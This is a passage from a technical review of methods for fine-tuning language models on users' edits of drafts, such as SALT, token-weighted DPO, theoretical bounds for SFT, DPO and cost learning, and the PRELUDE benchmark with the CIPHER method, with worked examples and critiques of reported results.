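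Yao and colleagues also applied SALT to the old examples, using what they call imitation edits. The model drafts a summary of an old conversation, and they treat the existing human-written summary as an edit of that draft. This needs no new annotation, but because the human wrote the summary without seeing the draft, the two differ in 45.59% of tokens, compared with 6.17% for real edits. To avoid penalising harmless differences in wording, they penalised only runs of two or more unmatched tokens and dropped pairs in which more than 60% of the draft was unmatched. This reduced the share of changed tokens to 19.07% and removed about a fifth of the data.

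Replay made a large difference in an experiment on news summaries. Yao and colleagues took a model trained to summarise CNN articles and trained it further on imitation edits from XSum, a dataset with a different style of summary. They scored it with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. On CNN articles, the score fell from 36.24 to 26.02 with SFT and to 28.64 with SALT. When they added replayed imitation edits to SALT, the CNN score rose to 37.71, slightly above the original, while the XSum score fell only from 27.03 to 26.10.

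### What SALT gained on clinical notes

For the main experiment, Yao and colleagues started with T5-small, a language model they had trained on 63,000 doctor–patient conversations. Ten physicians edited 215 notes, with no instructions on how to edit them. Seventy notes from seven of the physicians supplied 1,279 training triples, each covering one part of a note. The other 145 notes were for evaluation and testing.

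| Training on the edits | ROUGE-1, edited notes (95% interval) | ROUGE-1, original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.07 |
| SFT | 57.77 (±0.28) | 34.27 |
| SALT | 58.39 (±0.57) | 34.79 |
| SFT with ordinary replay | 59.57 (±0.47) | 35.55 |
| SALT with replayed imitation edits | 60.43 (±0.61) | 36.26 |

SALT alone beats SFT by 0.62 points, and the intervals overlap. Ordinary replay adds 1.80 points to SFT without using any removed words. Most of the improvement from 57.77 to 60.43 therefore seems to come from replay, not from sorting the words.

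Results with T5-large are also mixed. Without replay, SFT scored 64.28 and SALT 63.47, while with replay SALT scored 64.71 and SFT 62.49. But the physicians had edited T5-small's drafts, so SALT was penalising the smaller model's mistakes rather than T5-large's own.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether the retrained T5-small repeated words that physicians had removed. The model trained with SALT used about 5% fewer of these words than the one trained with SFT, but it also used about 7% fewer of the words physicians had added. When they trained on the drafts alone, use of both removed and added words fell by about 17%, which suggests that the penalty makes the model's output more cautious in general. SALT did better when they counted only medical terms, using 1% fewer of the removed terms and 7% more of the added ones.

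### Do the shared words mislead DPO?

Yao and colleagues then compared SALT with DPO, using a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. On ROUGE-1, SALT scored 0.394 and SFT scored 0.381, while DPO scored 0.379 with β = 0.1 and 0.372 with β = 0.5. On METEOR, another measure of overlap, SALT again scored highest, at 0.320, but DPO with β = 0.1 beat SFT by 0.301 to 0.292.

They suggest that DPO does badly because it penalises the whole draft, even though the user kept most of it. We can check this by splitting DPO's loss into words, since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. In the aspirin example, the methods push in these directions:

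| Word and what precedes it | SFT | SALT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "patient", at the start of both | up | up | none |
| "takes", after "patient" | down, indirectly | down | down |
| "aspirin", after "patient takes one" | none | up | down |
| "daily", after "patient takes one aspirin" | none | down | down |
| "doesn't", after "patient" | up | up | up |
| "aspirin", after "patient doesn't want to take" | up | up | up |

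(SFT lowers "takes" indirectly because it raises "doesn't" in the same position, and the probabilities there must sum to one.)

So the explanation holds only for shared words before the first change. DPO doesn't penalise these words because they have the same context in both texts, so their terms cancel. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), a project on reasoning models, masks them out of the loss, but in standard DPO the mask makes no difference. After the first change, the contexts differ, so the terms no longer cancel. DPO then lowers the probability of "aspirin" in the draft even though the user kept it. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) likewise points out that when two programs differ in a single segment, the shared beginning has no effect, but DPO penalises correct code after the faulty segment. The problem is therefore worst when the first change comes early.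 In the email to Priya, the first word changes, so no terms cancel.

The GPT-2 test is too small to show how much this matters. It used one dataset and two values of β, reported no uncertainty intervals, and relied on drafts written by T5-small. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on larger models, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They had no clinicians' edits, so they asked GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to add errors to good discharge summaries and used the damaged versions as the rejected text.

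With GPT-4's small edits, SALT beat DPO on all three automatic measures for both Llama 2 and GPT-2, though the margin on Llama 2 was sometimes tiny (40.50 against 40.47 on one version of ROUGE). Two medical students also compared each model's summaries with those of the SFT baseline. They preferred Llama 2's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time when it was trained with SALT and 60% of the time when it was trained with DPO. For GPT-2, the figures were 72% with SALT and 78% with DPO.

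GPT-3.5 tended to rewrite whole sentences. With its edits, DPO scored best on every measure for GPT-2, while the results for Llama 2 were split. Mishra and colleagues think that long rewrites make it harder to match words between the original and edited text, so SALT rewards and penalises the wrong ones. If so, SALT is suited to light edits.

They also asked the GPT models to correct a small model's drafts, which is closer to what users do. Llama 2 trained on these corrections performed well below the SFT baseline. But the corrections were poor. In a sample of ten, medically trained annotators preferred GPT-4's corrected version to the draft only about 27% of the time.

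### Marking spans and letting the model rewrite them

Correcting a long answer is demanding. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark answers instead of correcting them. Annotators read pairs of answers by Llama 3.1 8B to questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. They highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better answer.

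The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, producing a complete answer after each change. Each version forms a preference pair with the next, and the later version is the winner. Because the model writes the improvements itself, it is more likely to be able to learn to produce them than an edit like "at noon", which it would almost never have written.

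The dataset has 277 of these chains, with 1,303 rewriting steps. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they added highlights, about 9% more than the 419 seconds it took when they only had to choose the better answer.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on different kinds of pair and rated the resulting models by Elo, the rating system used in chess:

| Training data | Examples | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
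|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on final versions | 277 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two separate answers, ranked | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Adjacent versions, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Adjacent versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

SFT on the final versions did not improve the model, so the improvement came from contrasting better and worse versions. With human judges, the gap between the last model and the one trained on ranked answers is 169 points, or a win rate of about 73%. But this estimate rests on only 263 comparisons over 40 prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. GPT-4 judged far more comparisons and put the gap between 207 and 291 points.

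The intermediate steps may add little. Using all of them instead of just the original and final versions gained 22 points with human judges, which isn't statistically significant. CH-Wang and colleagues note that a half-corrected answer can be inconsistent in style, so it may not be better than the version before it. Using only pairs that stopped at the first rewrite did worse than using the same number of adjacent pairs, perhaps because those pairs reflect only the earliest complaint.

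They also found that training on adjacent versions with the standard DPO loss could make the model degenerate. They tried several losses and chose the one that did best on separate validation data. A variant designed for very similar texts did best for every kind of pair built from rewrites, while ordinary DPO did best for the ranked answers.

### Weighting the changed words in DPO

Another option is to keep DPO but give each word its own weight:

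−log σ(β Σ w′_t log [π(y′_t)/π_ref(y′_t)] − β Σ w_t log [π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t)]),

where every probability depends on x and the preceding words. Standard DPO sets all the weights to 1. *RLHF-V* (2023) used people's corrections to a model that describes images, and gave corrected segments a larger weight than unchanged ones.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, weight changed words during training, giving a word more weight the lower the probability the current model assigns it, up to a cap. With their best setting, changed words have weights between 2 and 4. They also made the two answers in each pair more alike by asking GPT-4 to edit the losing answer, using the winning one as a guide.

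They tested the two ideas separately. On question answering, standard DPO averaged 61.3% accuracy. Weighting alone raised this to 62.5%, edited pairs alone to 63.4%, and both together to 65.1%. So making the pairs more similar helped ordinary DPO, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. But these pairs were not very similar. Even the closest sixth had an edit distance of about 0.45, while the physicians had changed about 6% of tokens.

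DPO does worse when only a few tokens differ. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract structured records from text, where a right and a wrong record may differ by only one label. They tested six models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on a dataset of clinical messages. In four of the six, the main labels were less accurate after DPO than after SFT. Part of the problem is that DPO can make even preferred text less likely, as Tajwar and colleagues saw, and in this task that can include rare but correct labels.

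Their remedy adds an SFT loss for any word in the preferred record whose probability falls below a threshold. It raised accuracy on the main labels in all six models, by 1.3 to 6.6 points over SFT. Across two datasets, it beat the best competing method in 39 of 42 comparisons, and the competitors included other word-level versions of DPO. Protecting the correct words may therefore matter as much as finding the changed ones. SALT also protects the correct words, through its SFT loss on the edited text.

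Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, changed the weights only in the rejected text. They wanted to stop a model that talks with autistic children from agreeing with wrong answers, and trained it on 912 pairs in which GPT-4.1 had rewritten one reply to make the other. Their best setting gave changed words a weight of 2 and shared words 0.5. The shared beginning no longer cancels, because it counts fully in the preferred reply and half in the rejected one. The loss therefore rewards it, much as SALT does.

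A human expert judged whether replies avoided this kind of agreement. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 80% to 88% of replies did so with DPO and 89% to 93% with the weighted version. The test set has only 182 replies, so the difference on the best model is nine replies. On that model, one of the two AI judges slightly preferred OTPO, which sets weights by matching words with similar meanings in the two texts (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*).

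Lai and colleagues found that DPO moved the probabilities of the shared words further from the SFT model's than the weighted version did, while the two methods had almost the same effect on the changed words. DPO also made the model less likely to stop where a good reply should end. Its replies averaged 17.8 tokens, against 9.5 after SFT and 7.8 with the weighted version, and contained more repetition. This fits the word-by-word account, because the token that ends a reply is shared by both texts and always comes after the change. However, performance dropped when the weight on shared words approached zero, and Lai and colleagues think these words help keep the model stable.

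A word can also differ between two texts without being the reason one is better. Two newer methods therefore set the weights without relying on which words differ. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model judge the two responses and gives more weight to the words the model attends to while judging. This improved results on three chat benchmarks and needs only two extra passes through the model per example. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on rejected words when it estimates that the penalty would interfere with preferred behaviour, and never increases it.

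Weights can also be added to SFT. *HyperEdit* (2025), a method for training models to edit text on instruction, adds a second SFT loss that covers only the changed words. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains only on the replacement for a faulty passage, given the text before it. It also describes a DPO version that compares the old and new passages given the same preceding text. That version would have no shared ending to penalise, but nobody has yet compared it systematically with the SFT version.

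## Is an edit a demonstration, a preference or a cost?

The word-level methods all assume that the edited text is better than the draft, or at least worth imitating. Misra and colleagues ask what an edit is evidence of. They analyse three ways of training on whole drafts: SFT on the edited text, DPO on the pair, and reinforcement learning on a predicted edit cost. Each can be the best choice, depending on the user, the data and the models. The analysis of SFT and DPO relies on an assumption about how people edit, which also implies that rewriting a draft is equivalent to choosing between two finished texts.

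### From old logs to new drafts

The developer first trains the model on a log of n triples, whose drafts all came from the reference model. The model then writes T new drafts, users edit each one, and the aim is to keep the total cost of those edits low. The developer may keep adapting the model during this online phase, but T is usually too small for another round of fine-tuning, so most of the learning has to come from the log.

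The theory scores a policy by the penalised objective from before, J(π) = E[c(x, y)] + β KL(π || π_ref). Its minimum is π*, the reference model reweighted by exp(−c/β). A policy's excess is J(π) − J(π*), and by the same algebra that produced π*, this equals

β KL(π || π*),

averaged over contexts. So the excess is itself a reverse KL, and only π* brings it to zero.

SFT and DPO work as described earlier. The third learner fits a cost function f(x, y) to the logged edit distances by least squares, then looks for the policy that minimises the predicted cost plus the reverse-KL penalty.

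### What the balance equation assumes

A user who gets the plain email might change it into the brief one, and on another day might change the brief one into the plain one. Misra and colleagues assume that the optimal policy fixes the ratio between these two probabilities. Leaving out the context x, their balance equation is

q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y).

With β = 0.2, π* writes the brief email about 1.5 times as often as the plain one. If a user turns 30% of plain drafts into the brief email, they must also turn 20% of brief drafts into the plain one.

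Multiplying out gives π*(y) q(y′ | y) = π*(y′) q(y | y′), a condition called detailed balance. If a model wrote its drafts according to π*, users would turn y into y′ exactly as often as y′ into y. They would keep editing, but the edited texts would have the same distribution as the drafts.

The assumption also requires the user to have at least some probability γ of writing the response most likely under π*, whatever the draft.

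An example in the paper's appendix shows that such a user can exist. It has four possible responses, γ = 0.2, a reference model that writes each response with probability 1/4, and an edit distance of 1 for any change. Whatever the draft was, the user picks each of the first three responses with probability 0.8/4 = 0.2 and the fourth with probability 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4. If the pick matches the draft, the edit cost is 0. The average edit cost is therefore 0.8 for drafts of the first three responses and 0.6 for drafts of the fourth.

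The reference model is uniform, so π* makes the fourth response exp(0.2/β) times as likely as any other. The balance equation requires this factor to be 0.4/0.2 = 2, so β is 0.2/ln 2, or about 0.289. This makes π* equal to (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4), the distribution the user edits toward.

### How the reference model cancels

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. For edits, this now follows from the balance equation:

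1. Two texts y and y′ can enter the log in two ways. The reference model writes y and the user changes it to y′, with probability π_ref(y) q(y′ | y), or the reverse happens, with probability π_ref(y′) q(y | y′).
2. Given that the log contains this pair, the probability that y′ is the edited version is the first of these divided by their sum.
3. The balance equation lets us replace q(y′ | y) with q(y | y′) π*(y′)/π*(y). Now q(y | y′) appears in every term and cancels, which leaves π_ref(y) π*(y′) / [π_ref(y) π*(y′) + π_ref(y′) π*(y)].
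4. Divide the top and bottom by π_ref(y) π_ref(y′). Only the ratios π*/π_ref remain, and each equals exp(−c/β)/Z. The reference model has dropped out, and Z cancels too.

The result is

P(y′ preferred to y) = σ([c(y) − c(y′)] / β).

Yun and colleagues needed both texts in a pair to come independently from the same model. Here one text is an edit of the other, but the Bradley–Terry model still holds.

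In the four-response example, the probability that the reference model writes the first response and the user changes it to the fourth is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The probability of the reverse edit, from the fourth to the first, is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. So the fourth response is preferred in two thirds of these pairs. The formula gives the same value, σ(0.2/0.289) = σ(ln 2) = 2/3.

The main text of the paper prints this formula without dividing by β, which would give σ(0.2), or 0.55. The appendix has the correct version. The slip matters because it changes which DPO loss fits the data. The log of π*/π_ref already contains the cost divided by β, so the correct likelihood is

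σ(log [π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)] − log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)]),

which is DPO with a coefficient of 1 in place of the usual β. The appendix uses this loss for its theorem.

Standard DPO multiplies both logarithms by a coefficient b that the developer chooses. With unlimited data from this user, it would converge to a policy proportional to π_ref exp(−c/(bβ)), which is too concentrated if b is below 1. In the example, the fourth response should have probability 0.40, but it would get 0.57 with b = 0.5 and 0.997 with b = 0.1. Misra and colleagues tried these two values in their experiments, so the experiments don't test quite the same algorithm as the one in the theorem.

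### How far one edit moves a draft

The balance equation says that π* is a resting point for editing. The contraction lemma says that editing moves other policies toward it. It measures distance by total variation (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the model writes drafts from π, the distribution of edited texts satisfies

TV(edited, π*) ≤ (1 − γ) TV(π, π*).

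With probability γ, the user writes the favourite response regardless of the draft, so this part of the edited texts is the same for every model. The rest can depend on the draft, so at most a fraction 1 − γ of the difference between π and π* remains after editing. Editing leaves π* itself unchanged, so the edited texts are closer to π* than the drafts were.

In the four-response example, the uniform reference model is 0.15 away from π*. The lemma promises that edited texts are at most 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 away, but their actual distance is zero, because this user ignores the draft. (The user writes the fourth response with probability 0.4, so γ = 0.2 is a cautious lower bound, and the lemma also ignores the overlap at the other three responses.)

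A small change makes the example more realistic. Suppose the same user is busy, leaves half of all drafts alone, and treats the other half as before. The balance equation still holds, with the same π*, but the two approaches to training now come apart:

| | Each of the first three | Fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Edited texts, where SFT ends | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| π*, where DPO with coefficient 1 ends | 0.200 | 0.400 |

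SFT treats unedited drafts as demonstrations, so it ends halfway between the reference model and π*. DPO learns nothing from these drafts. When users do edit, the fourth response is still the preferred one in two thirds of its pairs, so DPO still ends at π*.

### SFT stops short of the optimum

This gap is what the bound for SFT describes. Let |Π| be the number of candidate policies, δ the chance of failure that the developer accepts, and D the average TV distance between the reference model and π*. With a number of edits on the order of

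log(|Π|/δ) / ε²,

SFT's excess is at most ε plus a floor proportional to (1 − γ)D, where γ is the lowest value over all contexts. Another version of the floor averages over contexts and uses √D, and the smaller of the two applies. More edits shrink ε but not the floor. The floor is low if users tend to write the best response outright, or if the reference model was already good.

The bound is very loose. For the busy user, the untrained model has an excess of about 0.007, and SFT reduces it to about 0.002. With the constants from the appendix, the bound allows an excess of at least 0.25, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement. It is more useful for showing what SFT's error depends on than for predicting the size of that error.

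The floor also comes from training only once, on edits of the original model's drafts. Misra and colleagues show that a developer can remove it by repeating SFT, each time on edits of the newest model's drafts. For the busy user, each round halves the distance to π*, from 0.15 to 0.075 to 0.0375. Their algorithm collects more edits each round, about 56% more when γ = 0.2, so that estimation error shrinks too. Over T drafts the total excess grows roughly as √T, so the average excess per draft tends to zero. But repeating SFT this way requires far more editing after deployment than the main setup, which has only a few online drafts.

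### DPO needs pairs that cover every policy

DPO has no floor and its bound doesn't contain γ. The number of edits that suffices is on the order of

C² log(|Π|/δ) / (s² ε²).

C is the preference coverage coefficient. It limits how much larger DPO's errors in comparing two responses can be on the responses a trained model would write than on the logged pairs. C is small when training can only reach policies close to the reference model. (The main text has C where the appendix's proof has C².)

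The other new quantity, s, is the slope of σ at the largest gap that the candidate policies allow. When one response is much better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so it is hard to tell a large difference in cost from a very large one. The slope is at most 1/4, so the factor 1/s² is at least 16. If candidate policies can make a response up to 10 times more or less likely than the reference does, 1/s² is about 650 times that minimum. If they can change the probability by up to 100 times, it is about six million times the minimum. Training would have to raise the probability of the "at noon" email by a factor of hundreds of billions to make it common.

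Without coverage, DPO can fail to distinguish π* from a worse policy, so the problem isn't only in the proof. Suppose the reference model writes just two emails, each half the time, and they need equally little editing. Then π* also writes each half the time. A policy that writes each of them 45% of the time and a third email, possibly nonsense, 10% of the time has the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two logged emails. This policy's reverse KL from the reference model is infinite, but DPO never computes it.

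*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen even when DPO's implied rewards are nearly correct for everything the reference model writes. With β = 0.2, the implied rewards of the policy above are off by only 0.02 on the two logged emails. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also points out that DPO can end at an arbitrary solution for responses outside the data, even when the dataset is infinitely large.

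Ordinary RLHF is safer here because it measures the reverse KL on the model's own outputs. Song and colleagues show that the reverse KL is bounded if the reward model's scores are, so the data only has to cover policies within that distance of the reference. They also add a reverse KL penalty to DPO. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), estimates the penalty from responses sampled from the model during training, which needs no new human labels. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO. Its KL from the reference was also lower, at 49 against DPO's 69. This fits the theory, though HyPO still won less often than ordinary RLHF.

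### Pessimism about rare drafts

The cost learner has a different problem with coverage. If the log contains only a few examples of some kind of draft, their average cost may be low by luck, and a policy that minimises predicted cost will then favour that kind of draft. Misra and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic cost. They keep every cost function that fits the log almost as well as the best one, and assign each response the highest cost that any of these functions predicts.

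Nobody can compute this maximum in general, and they didn't run this learner in their experiments. But it is easy to compute when there are only a few possible responses. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a version that takes the average reward for each response and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In terms of cost, the penalty is added:

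average cost + √(4 log(2SA/δ) / N),

where S is the number of contexts, A the number of responses, and N how often the log contains this response in this context. The learner then puts these costs into the closed-form solution.

Suppose the log holds 1,000 drafts of the email to Priya, in the reference model's usual proportions, and the average costs happen to be exactly right. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.05:

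| | Stiff | Plain | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the log | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Average cost | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Penalty for uncertainty | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Policy without the penalty | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Policy with the penalty | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The pessimistic learner prefers the plain email because the brief one's low cost was estimated from only 100 drafts. With 100,000 drafts, the penalties would be a tenth as large and the learner would again prefer the brief email, at 0.52.

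In the general case, the cost learner needs a number of edits on the order of

[log(|Π|/δ) + K d log(|F|/δ)] / ε²,

where |F| is the number of candidate cost functions, which must include the true one. K is the policy coverage coefficient, the average of (π*/π_ref)² over the reference model's responses. Because the learner is pessimistic, the log only has to cover what π* would write, not what every candidate policy might write. For the three emails, K is 1.07 when β = 1 and about 3.4 when β = 0.2, so a weaker penalty calls for more data.

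The last quantity, d, is the eluder dimension, which measures how hard the costs are to learn from examples. It is the length of the longest sequence of drafts in which, for each draft, two cost functions can nearly agree on all the earlier drafts and still disagree on that one. d is small if cost is a weighted sum of a few features, such as length and formality, but as large as the number of drafts if every draft has its own unrelated cost.

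This bound doesn't use the balance equation. The objective measures edit distance, so learning doesn't require a theory of why people edit.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pessimistic learner can bring the excess down to ε with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, rather than the 1/ε² in Misra and colleagues' bound. Cutting the excess from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. The improvement comes from the reverse-KL objective, which is roughly quadratic near π*. There, an error e in the predicted cost changes log-probabilities by about e/β. The excess is β times a KL divergence, which grows with the square of that change, so the excess is about e²/β. Since e shrinks as 1/√n, the excess shrinks as 1/n.

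Zhao and colleagues also show that reverse KL can't avoid the need to cover π*, while some other divergences can, without any pessimism.

Ji and colleagues find that the faster rate requires a penalty strength β of at least about √(SAC*/n), where C* is the largest value of π*/π_ref. With a smaller β, the excess shrinks only as 1/√n, and no other learner can do much better in the worst case. For the three emails in a single context, ignoring constants and logarithms, the fast rate starts at about 400 logged drafts when β = 0.2 and at about 30 million when β = 0.001, the value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common.

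### When each learner wins

| | SFT | DPO | Cost learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | y′ | y and y′ | y and its edit distance |
| Needs the balance equation | yes | yes | no |
| Error that more edits can't remove | (1 − γ)D, times a constant | none | none |
| What raises the number of edits | many candidate policies | poor coverage of any candidate policy | poor coverage of π*, complicated costs |

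Misra and colleagues recommend SFT when its error floor is below what the developer can accept, which is likely when users rewrite drafts thoroughly or the model needs little improvement. They recommend DPO when preference coverage is good. The cost learner is the best choice when SFT's error floor is high, preference coverage is poor, the reference model still covers π* well, and the costs are simple.

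They also write that DPO can need far fewer edits than SFT when preference coverage is good. By their formulas, this holds only for targets that SFT can't reach. C is at least 1 because the reference model is normally one of the candidate policies, and s is at most 1/4, so the DPO formula contains a factor of at least 16 that the SFT formula lacks. SFT has the better guarantee for a developer who can accept the floor.

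These are also upper bounds on the number of edits each method needs. A method may need far fewer in practice, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that a method is better. The developer can't calculate most of the quantities in the bounds, because γ, D and both coverage coefficients depend on the unknown π*.

### Do people edit like this?

The balance equation does a lot of work in the results for SFT and DPO, and there are reasons to doubt it.

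In practice, developers choose β to control how far the model moves, but in the theory it is determined by the user's behaviour. In the four-response example, β is 0.289 for the original user and 0.144 for the busy one, because leaving half the drafts alone halves every cost without changing which responses the user favours. Misra and colleagues assume that the developer knows β and don't say how to measure it.

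Often no value of β satisfies the balance equation. The user's edits determine the costs, and the costs and the reference model determine π*, but the equation also requires π* to match those edits. Suppose the original user gets drafts from a different model, which writes the first response 40% of the time and the others 20% each. The first two responses still have the same cost, so π* makes the first twice as likely as the second, whatever β is. But the user edits as before, turning each into the other equally often, so the equation fails.

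DPO with coefficient 1 still gives a sensible result in this case. The reference model cancels from the odds of each pair before π* enters the derivation, so DPO ends at the distribution that the user's editing leaves unchanged, which is still (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4). This differs from the policy given by the theorem, the reverse-KL optimum, which is (0.33, 0.17, 0.17, 0.33) with β = 0.289. DPO's policy needs slightly less editing, 0.72 per draft against 0.73.

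Many real edits also go in only one direction. Someone who corrects a wrong dose doesn't later change the right dose back to the wrong one. The balance equation would then hold only if π* gave the wrong dose zero probability, but π* gives some probability to everything the reference model can write. When an edit adds new information, π* can instead give the edited text too little probability. With β = 0.2 and the earlier reference probability of one in a trillion, π* almost never writes the "at noon" email, so under the equation a user with a brief draft could add "at noon" less than twice in a hundred billion drafts. A much smaller β would allow this edit more often, but the same β has to fit every other pair of texts.

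Besides the balance equation, the proof for DPO assumes that each logged pair consists of one text from the reference model and another drawn independently from π*. Under the balance equation, this is true only if the edited text doesn't depend on the draft, as in the four-response example. Real edited texts usually share most of their words with the draft, so the log provides little evidence about how very different emails compare. The proof is easy to repair for the busy user, but the repair doubles C. For a user who only ever makes small changes, the repair could increase C enormously.

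The example's user is also strange in that they change 72% of the model's drafts even when it writes them according to π*, and the edited texts are no better on average than the drafts. The user would still change 60% of the drafts from a model that always wrote the fourth response. Misra and colleagues leave it to future work to relax their assumptions and test their algorithms with human users.

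A theory of edits can start from less. Misra and colleagues write that they know of no earlier one, but Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, had already analysed the preference reading without a balance equation. They assume only that an edit achieves at least a fraction α of the possible improvement:

R(y′) − R(y) ≥ α [R(best) − R(y)] − ξ,

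where R is the user's private measure of quality and ξ allows for edits that help too little or make things worse. If quality is minus the edit cost, a user who changes the stiff email into the plain one gains 0.4 out of a possible 0.7, so α is 0.57. The user never has to write the best response, and corrections that go in only one direction are fine.

Their learner retrains on draft–edit pairs as they arrive. Its average shortfall from the best possible response is at most

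(total ξ + total loss of the preference learner) / (αT).

Edits that improve a draft half as much therefore double the bound, but they don't stop it from falling toward zero unless users keep making bad edits. When quality is a weighted sum of features, the preference learner's part of this bound shrinks as 1/√T, however many responses are possible, because the user supplies a better response and the model doesn't have to find it by trial and error. For language models, Tucker and colleagues can't prove that the preference learner's loss stays small. Their result also requires users to keep editing the current model's drafts, so a developer can't use it to work out how much can be learned from an old log.

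## Which way of learning from edits worked best with simulated users?

In theory, SFT, DPO or the cost learner can work best, depending on quantities that a developer usually can't measure. Researchers can instead try the methods on the same user and count the edits. This takes thousands of edits from someone whose preferences the researcher already knows, so researchers have used language models to simulate the user.

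### PRELUDE and its hidden preferences

Gao and colleagues built a test called PRELUDE, in which an assistant summarises documents or turns rough notes into emails. Each task runs for 200 rounds. The texts come from five sources for summaries and four for emails, in mixed order, and the simulated user wants something different for each source. For summaries, the preferences were roughly these:

| Text to summarise | What the user wants |
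|---|---|
| News article | a playful story for young children |
| Reddit post | a brief, emotional piece addressed to "you" |
| Wikipedia page | brief bullet points |
| Paper abstract | a tweet in simple English, with emojis |
| Movie review | direct questions and answers |

The assistant isn't given the source of a text or the user's preferences. It writes a draft and gets the user's edited version back. The score is the total edit distance in tokens over all 200 rounds, so mistakes made while learning count too. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user.

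### CIPHER writes the preference down

CIPHER is Gao and colleagues' name for their own method, the one that leaves the model's parameters alone and puts a written preference in the prompt. Each round has five steps:

1. CIPHER turns the new text into a vector and finds the past texts with the most similar vectors (either one or five of them).
2. It looks up the preference stored with each. If there are five, a language model condenses them into a short phrase.
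3. The assistant writes its draft with that phrase in the prompt.
4. If the user changes more than a small amount, a language model compares the two versions and writes a phrase that explains the change. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the phrase it just used.
5. It stores the phrase with the vector of the new text.

If the user turned the stiff email to Priya into the brief one, CIPHER might store "informal, no pleasantries" and use it for the next note to a colleague.

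Gao and colleagues compared CIPHER with several other ways of using the same edits and with an oracle that always had the true preference in its prompt. MPNET and BERT are models that turn text into vectors.

| Method | Total edits, summaries | Total edits, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Five similar past edits as examples (MPNET) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
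| The same, but the model first states the preference | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, five preferences (MPNET) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER, five preferences (BERT) | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| Oracle | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The best version of CIPHER, which differed between the two tasks, cut edits by just under a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. On summaries, the simulated user still changed about 165 tokens per draft, compared with 33 for the oracle. In the failures Gao and colleagues examined, the language model had most often explained an edit incompletely. For example, it tended to miss that the user wanted something short or written in the second person.

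Learning a single preference for all summaries was worse than learning nothing. For example, if a model writes every summary as a children's story, a user who wants bullet points will have to correct a lot. CIPHER also used fewer tokens than showing the model past edits, because a phrase is much shorter than a pair of summaries. Over 200 summaries, it used about 300,000 tokens, compared with 800,000 for the method with five examples.

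It is less clear why CIPHER did so well on emails. Only about 26% of the past texts it retrieved came from the right source, roughly what random retrieval would give with four sources. That suggests most of the gain didn't come from recognising the kind of email. But the preference CIPHER used was closest to the true one in 36% to 49% of rounds, which is hard to reconcile with near-random retrieval, because that should have kept the share near 25%. The version with the lowest share, 36%, needed the fewest edits.

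### Checks on the simulated user

Gao and colleagues gave seven people 15 pairs of summaries to compare, along with the preference each summary was supposed to meet. By majority vote, CIPHER beat the method with five examples in 11 of the 15 pairs. It won only about a quarter of its comparisons with the oracle.

Three people also edited a mixture of 20 summaries from CIPHER and the oracle, again with the preference in front of them. On average, each person made 211 edits to CIPHER's summaries and 98 to the oracle's, and left 60% and 77% unchanged, respectively. They agreed with GPT-4 that the oracle's summaries were better, but they edited much less. If half the summaries came from each method, they made about 21 edits per CIPHER summary, while GPT-4 had averaged 165 over the full run. Because they were applying someone else's preference, the exercise doesn't show whether CIPHER could have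 learned their own.

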